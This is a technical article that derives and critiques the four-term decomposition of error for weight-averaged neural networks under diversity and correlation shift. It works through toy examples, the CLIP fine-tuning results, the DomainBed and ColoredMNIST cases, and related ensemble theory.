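# The bias–variance–covariance–locality decomposition of weight averaging under distribution shift

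## Weight averaging, distribution shift and the sources of prediction error

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, entry by entry. The resulting network is no bigger than any of the originals and takes no more compute to run. It is often more accurate than they are, especially on data unlike their training data. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by splitting the expected error of an averaged network into four terms: bias, variance, covariance and locality.

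Weight averaging is older than deep learning. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, who averaged the successive points that a noisy optimisation procedure passes through. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) averaged a neural network's weights from several points late in a single training run. Ramé and colleagues instead average the final weights from separate runs.

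### Zero-shot and fine-tuned models

A network is a function $f(x,\theta)$ of an input $x$ and a list of weights $\theta$. For an image classifier, $x$ is a picture and the output is a score for each class, such as "lemon" or "bus". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training changes $\theta$ but not the form of $f$, so two networks of the same form have weight lists of the same length, which can be averaged.

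Most current classifiers get their weights in two stages, the first of which is pretraining on a large and varied dataset. CLIP, an OpenAI image model that is the standard test case in this literature, was pretrained on pictures and captions from the web. One component turns a picture into a vector, another turns a text into a vector, and pretraining moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use the pretrained model as a classifier by writing a caption for every class ("a photo of a lemon") and picking the class whose caption vector best matches the picture's. A pretrained model used this way, without training on the task's own examples, is a zero-shot model. We call its weights $\theta_0$.

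In the second stage, fine-tuning, training continues from $\theta_0$ on labelled examples of the task, such as ImageNet's more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. This produces a model with weights $\theta_1$. Fine-tuning can change every weight or only the last layer, which converts the picture's vector into class scores.

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on pictures like those in the fine-tuning set and often lowers it on others. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) still treats this trade-off as a central obstacle to relying on fine-tuned models, and weight averaging as one of the main remedies.

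### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Suppose there are $M$ networks to combine, the members, with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. Weight averaging runs one network on the mean weights:

$$f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)=f\Big(x,\ \tfrac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\theta_m\Big).$$

Prediction averaging, also known as ensembling, runs all $M$ networks and takes the mean of their outputs:

$$f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)=\tfrac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(x,\theta_m).$$

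Averaging the predictions of $M$ models takes $M$ times as much computation at every use as averaging their weights. The models need not have equal shares in either average. For a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant, Wortsman and colleagues use the weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$, where $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move along a straight line between the two.

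Weight averaging and prediction averaging differ because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights and computes $f(x;a,b)=b\cdot a\cdot x$. Members with $(a,b)=(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ both double their input, so the mean of their predictions is $2x$. The mean of their weights is $(1.5,\,1.5)$, which gives $2.25x$. If the second member is instead $(-2,-1)$, it still doubles its input and the mean prediction is still $2x$, but the mean weights are $(0,0)$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

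For this toy the gap has an exact form:

$$f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)=-\tfrac14\,(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)\,x.$$

The gap between the two kinds of average is a product of two differences between the members' weights, so it shrinks fast as the weights get closer and is zero if the members share either weight. The gap is also zero in real classifiers if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because the scores are linear in the weights that differ.

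In full networks, the bad case from the toy example is the normal one. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives something no better than an untrained network. Networks with a shared training history behave differently. For example, accuracy tends to stay high along the straight line between the weights of a zero-shot model and those of a model fine-tuned from it. Two sets of weights are called linearly mode connected when error stays low along the whole line between them.

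### Source, target and two kinds of shift

A model's training data come from the source distribution, and its test data come from a different distribution, the target. The difference between the two is a distribution shift. (Wortsman and colleagues use "target distribution" for the one they fine-tune on, which is called the source here.) The decomposition relies on the two kinds of shift defined in *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021).

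Diversity shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and testing. For example, the PACS dataset has about 10,000 images in seven classes and four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. If a classifier is trained on the first three styles and tested on sketches, the line drawings are unlike its training images, but a drawing of a horse is still labeled "horse".

Correlation shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs. Ye and colleagues built an example from NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in various settings. In their training data, nearly all the pictures taken in forests or on grass show animals, and nearly all those taken on snow or beaches show vehicles. The test data contain the same kinds of objects and backgrounds, but the pattern is reversed. Based on their counts, a classifier that used only the background would be right about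 96% of the time in training and 10% at test.

The formal version concerns features $z$ of the input that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or background. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of source and target, $\mathcal S$ the set of such features that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal T$ the set that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

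$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that are rare in either distribution from counting for much. To estimate the two numbers, Ye and colleagues train a network to guess which distribution a labelled example came from, and then compare the densities of the features it has learned. Some of their estimates:

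| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome (objects in four styles) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST (digits whose colour predicts the label) | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-A (photos that a standard classifier gets wrong) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-collection of the ImageNet test set) | 0.01 | 0.49 |

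The last three rows are measured against the original ImageNet, and the results are surprising. The estimated shift for ImageNet-R is mostly correlation shift, even though paintings and sculptures would seem to be a diversity shift from photographs. ImageNet-V2 has one of the highest correlation shifts in the table, even though it looks almost the same as ImageNet to a person. Most experiments that average zero-shot and fine-tuned weights use these test sets. The estimates may be unreliable, because the same method gave the medical dataset Camelyon17 a diversity shift of 1.07, with an error of 0.80, although the maximum possible value is 1.

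Ramé and colleagues restate the two shifts in terms of whole inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Diversity shift means $p_S(X)\neq p_T(X)$, and correlation shift means $p_S(Y\mid X)\neq p_T(Y\mid X)$, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target. But in NICO, a picture of a truck in a forest is labelled "truck" in both the source and target data. Ye and colleagues assume that the rule linking whole images to labels never changes, while the link between the background alone and the label does. So NICO counts as correlation shift under Ramé and colleagues' definition only if $X$ stands for the features a network relies on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the feature-based reading, describing correlation shift as a change or reversal, at test time, of spurious correlations in the training data.

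### Bias and variance

Why does a model err on the target at all? The classical answer for squared error separates what goes wrong in every training run from what goes wrong in some runs and not in others. Let $l$ stand for a learning procedure, meaning everything that determines a training run, and $\theta(l)$ for the weights it produces. Let $\bar f(x)=\mathbb E_l[f(x,\theta(l))]$ be the mean prediction on input $x$ over all possible runs. For an input with correct answer $y$,

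$$\mathbb E_l\big[(y-f(x,\theta(l)))^2\big]=\underbrace{(y-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_l\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The decomposition follows from writing the error as $(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$ and squaring it. The cross term is $2(y-\bar f)$ times the average of $\bar f-f$, which is zero by the definition of $\bar f$. Averaging over inputs from the target then gives the expected target error. Many textbooks add a third term for label noise, which Ramé and colleagues drop by assuming that each input has one correct answer.

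In a simplified example, a classifier trained only on photographs is given a sketch of a lemon. The example uses only its score for "lemon", which should be 1. Three training runs, assumed to be the only possible ones, give scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

- The squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.22.
- The mean prediction is 0.6, so the bias is 0.4 and its square 0.16.
- The squared deviations from 0.6 are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.06.

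The squared bias of 0.16 and the variance of 0.06 add up to the mean squared error of 0.22. Averaging the three predictions gives 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16, so it removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. If all three runs had scored the sketch at 0.6, averaging would have gained nothing. In practice, the members are a few draws from a vast number of possible runs, so some variance remains. How much remains depends on whether the members tend to err together, which the covariance term of the four-term formula accounts for.

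"Over all possible runs" needs spelling out, since nobody ever carries out more than a few. Ramé and colleagues put two things into a learning procedure: the training sample, drawn at random from the source, and a configuration that covers the starting weights, the settings (learning rate, for example), the length of training and all the random choices made along the way. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) splits the variance along similar lines, into a part due to the sample and a part due to the randomness of optimisation:

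$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{sample}}\big(\mathbb E_{\text{opt}}[f]\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{sample}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{opt}}(f)\big].$$

Someone who trains ten networks on one dataset with ten random seeds observes only the part of the variance that comes from the seeds. Averaging the ten networks' predictions can reduce only that part, because an unlucky training sample affects all ten alike.

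### When the average beats both endpoints

Wortsman and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, there was a mixing weight at which the averaged network was at least as accurate as both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model. For a large CLIP model, even the midpoint, $\alpha=0.5$, beat both on average over the five shifted sets, with 76.9% accuracy against 73.4% for the zero-shot model and 68.6% for the fine-tuned one. These results are better than the natural expectation that a network halfway between two others will behave like something halfway between them. *WaXup* (2026), which uses averaged weights as extra training data for a network that takes other networks' weights as input, states that expectation explicitly.

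Weight averaging does not improve every pair of networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet, using a variant of weight averaging that sets each model's share separately for each layer. For a substantial fraction of pairs, the merged model was worse than the better of its two original models on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The pairs that improved on both were those whose weights had moved in similar directions during fine-tuning.

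A straight-line average of two weight vectors can beat both of them under shift, and neither the toy network nor the ordinary bias–variance formula explains why. Ramé and colleagues' decomposition is one proposed explanation. If the members' weights are close enough, averaging them does nearly the same as averaging their predictions, and so reduces variance. An older, competing explanation, proposed by Izmailov and colleagues, is based on the flatness of the loss surface (error as a function of the weights). In this view, averaging lands in the middle of a wide low-error region, where a shift does little harm. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to distribution shift in *SWAD*, and *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) still gives it as the common intuition.

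## The four-term decomposition and its derivation

The decomposition builds on a result about prediction averaging. In *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, Ueda and Nakano (1996) wrote the expected error of an averaged prediction in terms of the members' bias, variance and covariance, plus label noise. Ramé and colleagues dropped the noise term and added a fourth term, locality, to cover the difference between averaging predictions and averaging weights.

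An equivalent formula appeared earlier in Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, as Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) point out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*. The return on a portfolio is an average of the returns on its holdings. Adding holdings lowers the risk only to the extent that they don't all rise and fall together, and the same is true of adding models to an average.

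### Averaging predictions

Suppose $M$ learning procedures $l_1,\dots,l_M$ produce members with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. The procedures are identically distributed but may depend on each other. Every member then has the same mean prediction $\bar f(x)$ and the same variance on a given input $x$.

The averaged prediction $f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)$ also varies from one set of training runs to the next, so the ordinary bias–variance formula applies to it:

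$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2\big]=\big(y-\mathbb E[f_{\mathrm{ENS}}]\big)^2+\mathbb E\big[(f_{\mathrm{ENS}}-\mathbb E[f_{\mathrm{ENS}}])^2\big].$$

The mean of the averaged prediction is the average of the $M$ members' means, which all equal $\bar f(x)$. So the averaged prediction has the same bias as a single member, however large $M$ is.

For the second part, let $d_m=f(x,\theta_m)-\bar f(x)$ be the deviation of member $m$ from the mean prediction. The deviation of the averaged prediction is the average of the $d_m$. With two members, its square is $\tfrac14(d_1^2+d_2^2+2d_1d_2)$. With $M$ members,

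$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\tfrac1M\sum_m d_m\Big)^2\Big]=\frac1{M^2}\sum_m\mathbb E[d_m^2]+\frac1{M^2}\sum_{m\neq m'}\mathbb E[d_m d_{m'}].$$

Multiplying out the square of a sum of $M$ terms gives $M^2$ products. In $M$ of them a deviation multiplies itself, and the expected value is the variance. In the other $M(M-1)$ the deviations belong to two different members, and the expected value is the covariance. Dividing by $M^2$ leaves a factor of $1/M$ on the variance and $(M-1)/M$ on the covariance:

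$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

This is Ueda and Nakano's formula for identically distributed members and noise-free labels. Ramé and colleagues use a single covariance for every pair of members, which identical distribution alone does not guarantee. If members 1 and 2 shared a training sample and member 3 had its own, the pairs would have different covariances. The formula still holds if "cov" stands for the mean covariance over all pairs, as Brown and colleagues define it.

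### From averaged predictions to averaged weights

A weight-averaged network makes one prediction, not $M$, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Ramé and colleagues address this by showing, in their Lemma 1, that averaging weights gives nearly the same output as averaging predictions if the members' weights are close together. They adapted the lemma in part from Izmailov and colleagues' work on averaging weights within a single training run.

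Let $\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ be the mean of the members' weights and $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ the distance and direction from the mean to member $m$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the mean approximates each member's prediction by a linear function of $\Delta_m$, with an error of the order of its squared length:

$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})^{\top}\Delta_m+O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

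Now average this over the members. The left side becomes $f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)$. The first term on the right is the same for every member, so it stays $f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)$. The gradient is also the same for every member, so the linear terms add up to the gradient times $\sum_m\Delta_m$. That sum is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Only the second-order terms are left:

$$f_{\mathrm{ENS}}(x)-f_{\mathrm{WA}}(x)=O(\Delta^2),\qquad \Delta=\max_m\|\Delta_m\|.$$

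The notation $O(\Delta^2)$ means that the size of the gap is at most some constant times $\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ is small. The lemma does not specify the constant or the sign of the gap.

The toy network $f(x;a,b)=b\cdot a\cdot x$ shows the cancellation. Members with $(a,b)=(2,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1.5)$ multiply their input by 2 and 1.5. Their mean weights are $(1.5,\,1.25)$, so the averaged network multiplies by 1.875. In the expansion around the mean weights, the linear term is $+0.25x$ for the first member and $-0.25x$ for the second, so the two cancel. The second-order term is $-0.125x$ for both members, so it remains after averaging. The mean prediction is $1.75x$, which is $0.125x$ below the averaged network's output. Moving both members' weights halfway towards the mean would reduce this gap to a quarter of its size.

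It remains to go from predictions to errors. For squared error, the difference factorises:

$$(y-f_{\mathrm{WA}})^2-(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2=(f_{\mathrm{ENS}}-f_{\mathrm{WA}})\,(2y-f_{\mathrm{WA}}-f_{\mathrm{ENS}}).$$

The first factor is $O(\Delta^2)$ and the second is bounded if predictions are, so the two errors also differ by $O(\Delta^2)$.

### The four-term formula

Putting the lemma into Ueda and Nakano's formula, and averaging over test examples and over training runs, gives Ramé and colleagues' Proposition 1:

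$$\mathbb E_{L}\big[\mathcal E_T(\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})\big]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac1M\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

| Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|
| $p_T$ | the target distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ |
| $M$ | the number of members |
| $l$, $\theta(l)$ | a learning procedure (training sample from the source plus configuration) and the weights it produces |
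| $L$ | the $M$ learning procedures $l_1,\dots,l_M$ taken together; $\mathbb E_L$ averages over their joint distribution |
| $\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}$ | $\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m$, the mean of the members' weights |
| $\mathcal E_T(\theta)$ | $\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[(y-f(x,\theta))^2]$, the expected squared error on the target |
| $\bar f(x)$ | $\mathbb E_l[f(x,\theta(l))]$, the mean prediction over all possible runs |
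| $\text{bias}(x,y)$ | $y-\bar f(x)$ |
| $\text{var}(x)$ | $\mathbb E_l[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))^2]$ |
| $\text{cov}(x)$ | $\mathbb E_{l,l'}[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))(f(x,\theta(l'))-\bar f(x))]$, where $l$ and $l'$ belong to two different members |
| $\bar\Delta^2$ | $\mathbb E_L[\max_m\|\theta_m-\theta_{\mathrm{WA}}\|^2]$, the expected squared distance from the mean to the farthest member |

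The target distribution enters the formula only as the distribution of the test examples. The derivation does not depend on how the target differs from the source, so the formula also holds for test data from the source. The decomposition alone therefore cannot explain why weight averaging helps more under distribution shift. To explain this, Ramé and colleagues need separate arguments about how bias and variance grow as the target moves away from the source.

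### A worked example

Suppose that on some target the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.12 and the covariance 0.03, and ignore locality. One model has an expected error of $0.04+0.12=0.16$. Averaging four gives

$$0.04+\tfrac14(0.12)+\tfrac34(0.03)=0.04+0.03+0.0225=0.0925.$$

The formula is easier to read after a rearrangement:

$$\text{bias}^2+\text{cov}+\frac{\text{var}-\text{cov}}{M}.$$

Only the last part depends on $M$. In the example it is $0.09/M$, so the error falls towards $0.04+0.03=0.07$ as $M$ grows.

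| Members | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1600 |
| 2 | 0.1150 |
| 4 | 0.0925 |
| 10 | 0.0790 |
| 20 | 0.0745 |
| No limit | 0.0700 |

Adding a second member achieves half of the maximum gain from averaging, while going from 10 members to 20 adds only 5% of it. Ramé and colleagues' results on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets that each include several styles or settings, have roughly this shape, although they measure accuracy rather than squared error. The single run with the best validation accuracy scored 65.6% on average, and averages of 5, 20 and 60 runs scored 67.1%, 67.6% and 68.0%. A $1/M$ curve through the scores for 5 and 20 runs gives 67.7% for 60 runs. The remaining 0.3 points may be noise, or may arise because the 60 runs used three different splits of the training data, which should lower the covariance.

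Runs with different random seeds can still covary because of whatever else they have in common. If the members share one training sample and are otherwise independent, the covariance equals the part of the variance due to the sample, and $\text{var}-\text{cov}$ is the part due to the randomness of optimisation. In the example, the sample would account for 0.03 of the variance and the seeds for 0.09. The division between bias and covariance therefore depends partly on whether the training sample is treated as random or fixed. If it is treated as fixed, the 0.03 (on average over samples) counts as squared bias, because it is then an error that every run makes, but the floor is still 0.07.

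Recent theories of merging language models contain similar formulas, but for the weights rather than the predictions. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) considers $n$ models whose weights have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. As $n$ grows, the variance of the merged weights falls towards $\sigma^2\rho$, which is zero only if the models are uncorrelated. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights are independent draws from one distribution. Its predicted loss is a constant plus a term that shrinks as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of merged models. Assuming independence removes the covariance from this formula, but it is a strong assumption for models with the same ancestor and overlapping training data.

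### Comparison with the members

Subtracting the expected error of a single member, $\text{bias}^2+\text{var}$, from the four-term formula gives Ramé and colleagues' Lemma 3:

$$\mathbb E_L[\mathcal E_T(\theta_{\mathrm{WA}})]-\mathbb E_l[\mathcal E_T(\theta(l))]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}[\text{cov}(x)-\text{var}(x)]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias cancels because the average and its members have the same bias. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their variances. The two variances are equal here, so $\text{cov}\le\text{var}$ and the first term on the right is never positive. Apart from the locality remainder, the averaged network is therefore at least as good as a member in expectation. In the worked example, the difference is $\tfrac34(0.03-0.12)=-0.0675$, a drop from 0.16 to 0.0925. If all members make the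 same predictions, covariance equals variance and averaging gives no gain.

An older result gives the same inequality without any expectation over training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered one fixed set of networks and one input. Write $f_m$ for the prediction of network $m$. Then

$$(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(y-f_m)^2}_{\text{mean error of the members}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

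The proof again uses the fact that deviations from a mean sum to zero. When $y-f_m$ is written as $(y-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})-(f_m-f_{\mathrm{ENS}})$, squared and averaged over $m$, the cross term vanishes. The ambiguity is a mean of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the squared error of the averaged prediction therefore never exceeds the average squared error of the members. Krogh and Vedelsby prove this for unequal shares too, as long as the shares are non-negative and sum to one.

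Brown and colleagues worked out how the ambiguity decomposition relates to Ueda and Nakano's. For identically distributed members, the link is short:

$$\mathbb E_L[\text{ambiguity}]=\text{var}-\Big(\frac1M\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}\Big)=\frac{M-1}{M}(\text{var}-\text{cov}).$$

So Lemma 3 is the ambiguity decomposition averaged over training runs, with the locality remainder added. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained groups of decision trees on random resamples of a California housing dataset and averaged their predictions. As they added trees, the average bias and variance of the trees stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from the growing expected ambiguity. The trees did not have to become more different from each other, because the factor $(M-1)/M$ in the expected ambiguity grows with the number of trees $M$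 even if variance and covariance stay fixed.

The ambiguity is useful in practice because it does not involve $y$. Given several networks and unlabelled target inputs, we can compute exactly how much lower the squared error of the averaged prediction is than the networks' average squared error. But this gives no upper limit on the error that remains. Krogh and Vedelsby note that networks must have a large mean error on any input where they disagree strongly, but that they may also agree and all be wrong.

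All these results compare averaging with the mean error of the members, and the best member can have a much lower error. In the lemon example, averaging the three predictions reduces the squared error to 0.16, but the best of the three runs has an error of 0.01. Identically distributed members have the same expected error before training, but some turn out better than others once trained.

Poor members can therefore make an average worse, even when their weights are close to the rest. Ramé and colleagues attribute weak results on TerraIncognita, a DomainBed dataset of wild animals photographed at different locations, to some bad runs. With a randomly initialised last layer, averaging all 20 runs gave 48.9% accuracy. Ranking the runs by validation accuracy and adding each to the average only if validation accuracy did not fall gave 50.5%. Krogh and Vedelsby had seen the same issue in prediction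 averaging, where the best share for a network can be zero if the network is inaccurate enough or too similar to the others.

The phrase "apart from the locality remainder" also matters. The two toy networks whose weights average to zero make identical predictions, so their variance and covariance are equal, and all the error added by averaging their weights comes from the remainder.

### What the derivation assumes

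The derivation rests on six assumptions, some of them much easier to give up than others.

- Squared error. The cross terms vanish because the error is a square and the combination is a plain mean. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition, wrongly, as the reason why all ensembles work. Other losses need other formulas, and for plain classification error the benefit of disagreement depends on the correct label.
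- Noise-free labels. Each input has one correct answer. This is harmless to drop: as Brown and colleagues explain, $y$ becomes the expected label and the formula gains a constant equal to the variance of the noise.
- Identically distributed members. This is why a single bias and a single variance can stand for all the members. Ueda and Nakano's formula also covers members with different distributions, with averages over members in place of the single values, but then the members' biases can partly cancel, as may happen with a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant.
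- Equal shares. If member $m$ has share $w_m$ and the other assumptions hold, the factor on the variance becomes $\sum_m w_m^2$ and the factor on the covariance $1-\sum_m w_m^2$. Equal shares make $\sum_m w_m^2$ as small as possible, so they are the best choice for identically distributed members. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, leave 68% of the variance in place of 50%.
- Close weights. Lemma 1 is useful only when $\Delta$ is small. In their experiments, Ramé and colleagues ask for less, namely that error stays low along the straight lines between the members' weights.
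- An expectation over runs. The formula gives the average result of repeating the whole experiment many times, with new training runs each time. The error of one particular averaged network can be higher or lower. Bias, variance and covariance are also averages over possible runs, so nobody can read them off a single trained model.

Independence is not on the list. The members may share data, starting weights and settings, and the covariance term accounts for the consequences.

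### Checkpoints from a single run

Ramé and colleagues train each member in a separate run, with settings drawn independently from one distribution, so the members are identically distributed. But they also want the formula to cover older methods such as SWAD, in which Cha and colleagues average checkpoints, which are weights saved at successive points in a single run. If $\theta_1$ is always the earliest checkpoint and $\theta_M$ the latest, the members are not identically distributed, because the first has had less training than the last.

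They solve this by putting the $M$ selected checkpoints in random order and letting $\theta_m$ be the checkpoint in position $m$. Each position is equally likely to hold any of the checkpoints, so all positions have the same distribution. Every pair of positions also has the same covariance, so one covariance can be used for all pairs. The order doesn't affect the mean of the weights, so the averaged network is exactly the one that SWAD produces.

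The shuffling does change what the terms mean. Suppose the right answer is 1 and there are two checkpoints, an early one with a mean prediction of 0.5 over possible runs and a late one with a mean of 0.7. Each has a variance of 0.03 around its own mean, and their covariance is 0.02. After shuffling, both positions have a mean of 0.6. The difference between early and late now counts as variance, which rises to 0.04, while the covariance falls to 0.01, because when one position holds the early checkpoint the other must hold the late one. The two changes cancel in the formula:

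$$\tfrac12(0.03)+\tfrac12(0.02)=\tfrac12(0.04)+\tfrac12(0.01)=0.025.$$

If we ignore locality, the average has a squared bias of 0.16 and an expected error of 0.185. This is below the expected error of a checkpoint picked at random, 0.20, so Lemma 3 holds. But the late checkpoint alone has an expected error of only $0.09+0.03=0.12$. For a single run, "no worse than the mean member" means no worse than a random checkpoint among those averaged, which few people would otherwise have used.

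## Bias: errors that every training run shares

Averaging the predictions of identically distributed members leaves their bias unchanged, because they all have the same mean prediction. Averaging their weights instead can change that mean only through the locality remainder, which could move it in either direction.

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging fails under correlation shift because bias dominates there. Their algebra is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than the name "correlation shift" suggests.

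### Four sources of bias on the target

Let $f_S(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$ in the source and $f_T(x)$ the correct answer in the target. Let $\mathcal X_S$ and $\mathcal X_T$ be the sets of inputs that can occur in each, and $\bar f(x)$ the mean prediction over training runs, as before. For an input that can occur in both,

$$f_T-\bar f=(f_T-f_S)+(f_S-\bar f).$$

Squaring this gives three terms. Inputs that occur only in the target add a fourth, because $f_S$ has no value there. Averaging over the target gives Ramé and colleagues' Proposition 4:

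$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[\text{bias}^2]=&\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}}+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_S-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{weighted source bias}}\\&+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}2(f_T-f_S)(f_S-\bar f)\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\setminus\mathcal X_S}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}.\end{aligned}$$

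The split is exact for any network and any size of shift. The weighted source bias is the ordinary bias of learning the source, except that each input is weighted by how often it occurs in the target. An input that is rare in the source but common in the target can therefore contribute a lot to this bias.

The interaction can be negative, so learning the source imperfectly can reduce the error on the target. Suppose the correct answer for some input is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the mean prediction is 0.9. Correlation shift then contributes 1, source bias 0.01 and the interaction $-0.2$, for a total of 0.81. The total would be 1 if the mean prediction matched the source exactly.

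Proposition 2 is a simpler version. It assumes that the source bias is small, meaning that $|f_S(x)-\bar f(x)|\le\epsilon$ for every input that can occur in the source. The weighted source bias is then at most $\epsilon^2$. If the difference between $f_T$ and $f_S$ is bounded, the interaction is of order $\epsilon$, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[\text{bias}^2]=\text{correlation shift}+\text{support mismatch}+O(\epsilon).$$

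Ramé and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for a large network with plenty of representative data and enough training. They expect it to hold for their own method and for SWAD. They are less sure about a method that averages all weights from the 100th training batch onwards, because 100 batches are too few to fit the training data.

### What the terms cover

Diversity shift contributes to the bias through support mismatch. If line drawings cannot occur in the source, all the bias on the sketches in PACS belongs to the support-mismatch term, even though Ye and colleagues estimate that PACS is almost purely a diversity shift. The source data do not constrain the labels of such inputs, so we cannot say in general how large the error is. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pretraining can help. A pretrained network may give a photo and a sketch of a horse similar features, so that the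 sketch falls within the source's support in feature space. Averaging does not reduce support mismatch, so it helps against diversity shift only to the extent that the runs also disagree.

The correlation-shift term covers fewer cases than its name suggests. It is zero for NICO, where the correct label of a whole picture never changes. The bias on a picture of a truck in a forest counts instead as support mismatch if trucks in forests can never occur in the source distribution, or as weighted source bias if they occur rarely. Proposition 2 assumes that weighted source bias is negligible.

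That assumption is doubtful when a dataset offers a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that ordinarily trained classifiers had consistently poor validation and test accuracy on minority groups, the examples for which the shortcut does not work. The same networks often classified the training examples from those groups perfectly because they had overfitted. A network can fit all its training data and still be badly biased on rare inputs from the source.

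### The ColoredMNIST test

The correlation-shift term is large in the ColoredMNIST dataset. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colours. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the data, 80% in another and 10% in a third. Ramé and colleagues tested on each part in turn after training on the other two.

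When the third part is the target, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. Because the labels are noisy, we take $f_S$ and $f_T$ to be expected labels and calculate the correlation-shift term from these percentages. If a digit's shape indicates class 1 and its colour indicates class 0, the probability of label 1 is 35% in the source and 96% in the target. If both indicate class 1, the probabilities are 94% and 25%. The mean squared difference between $f_S$ and $f_T$ over the target is 0.41, which would be the squared bias of a network that learned the source perfectly. A network that always outputs 0.5 would have a squared bias of 0.17.

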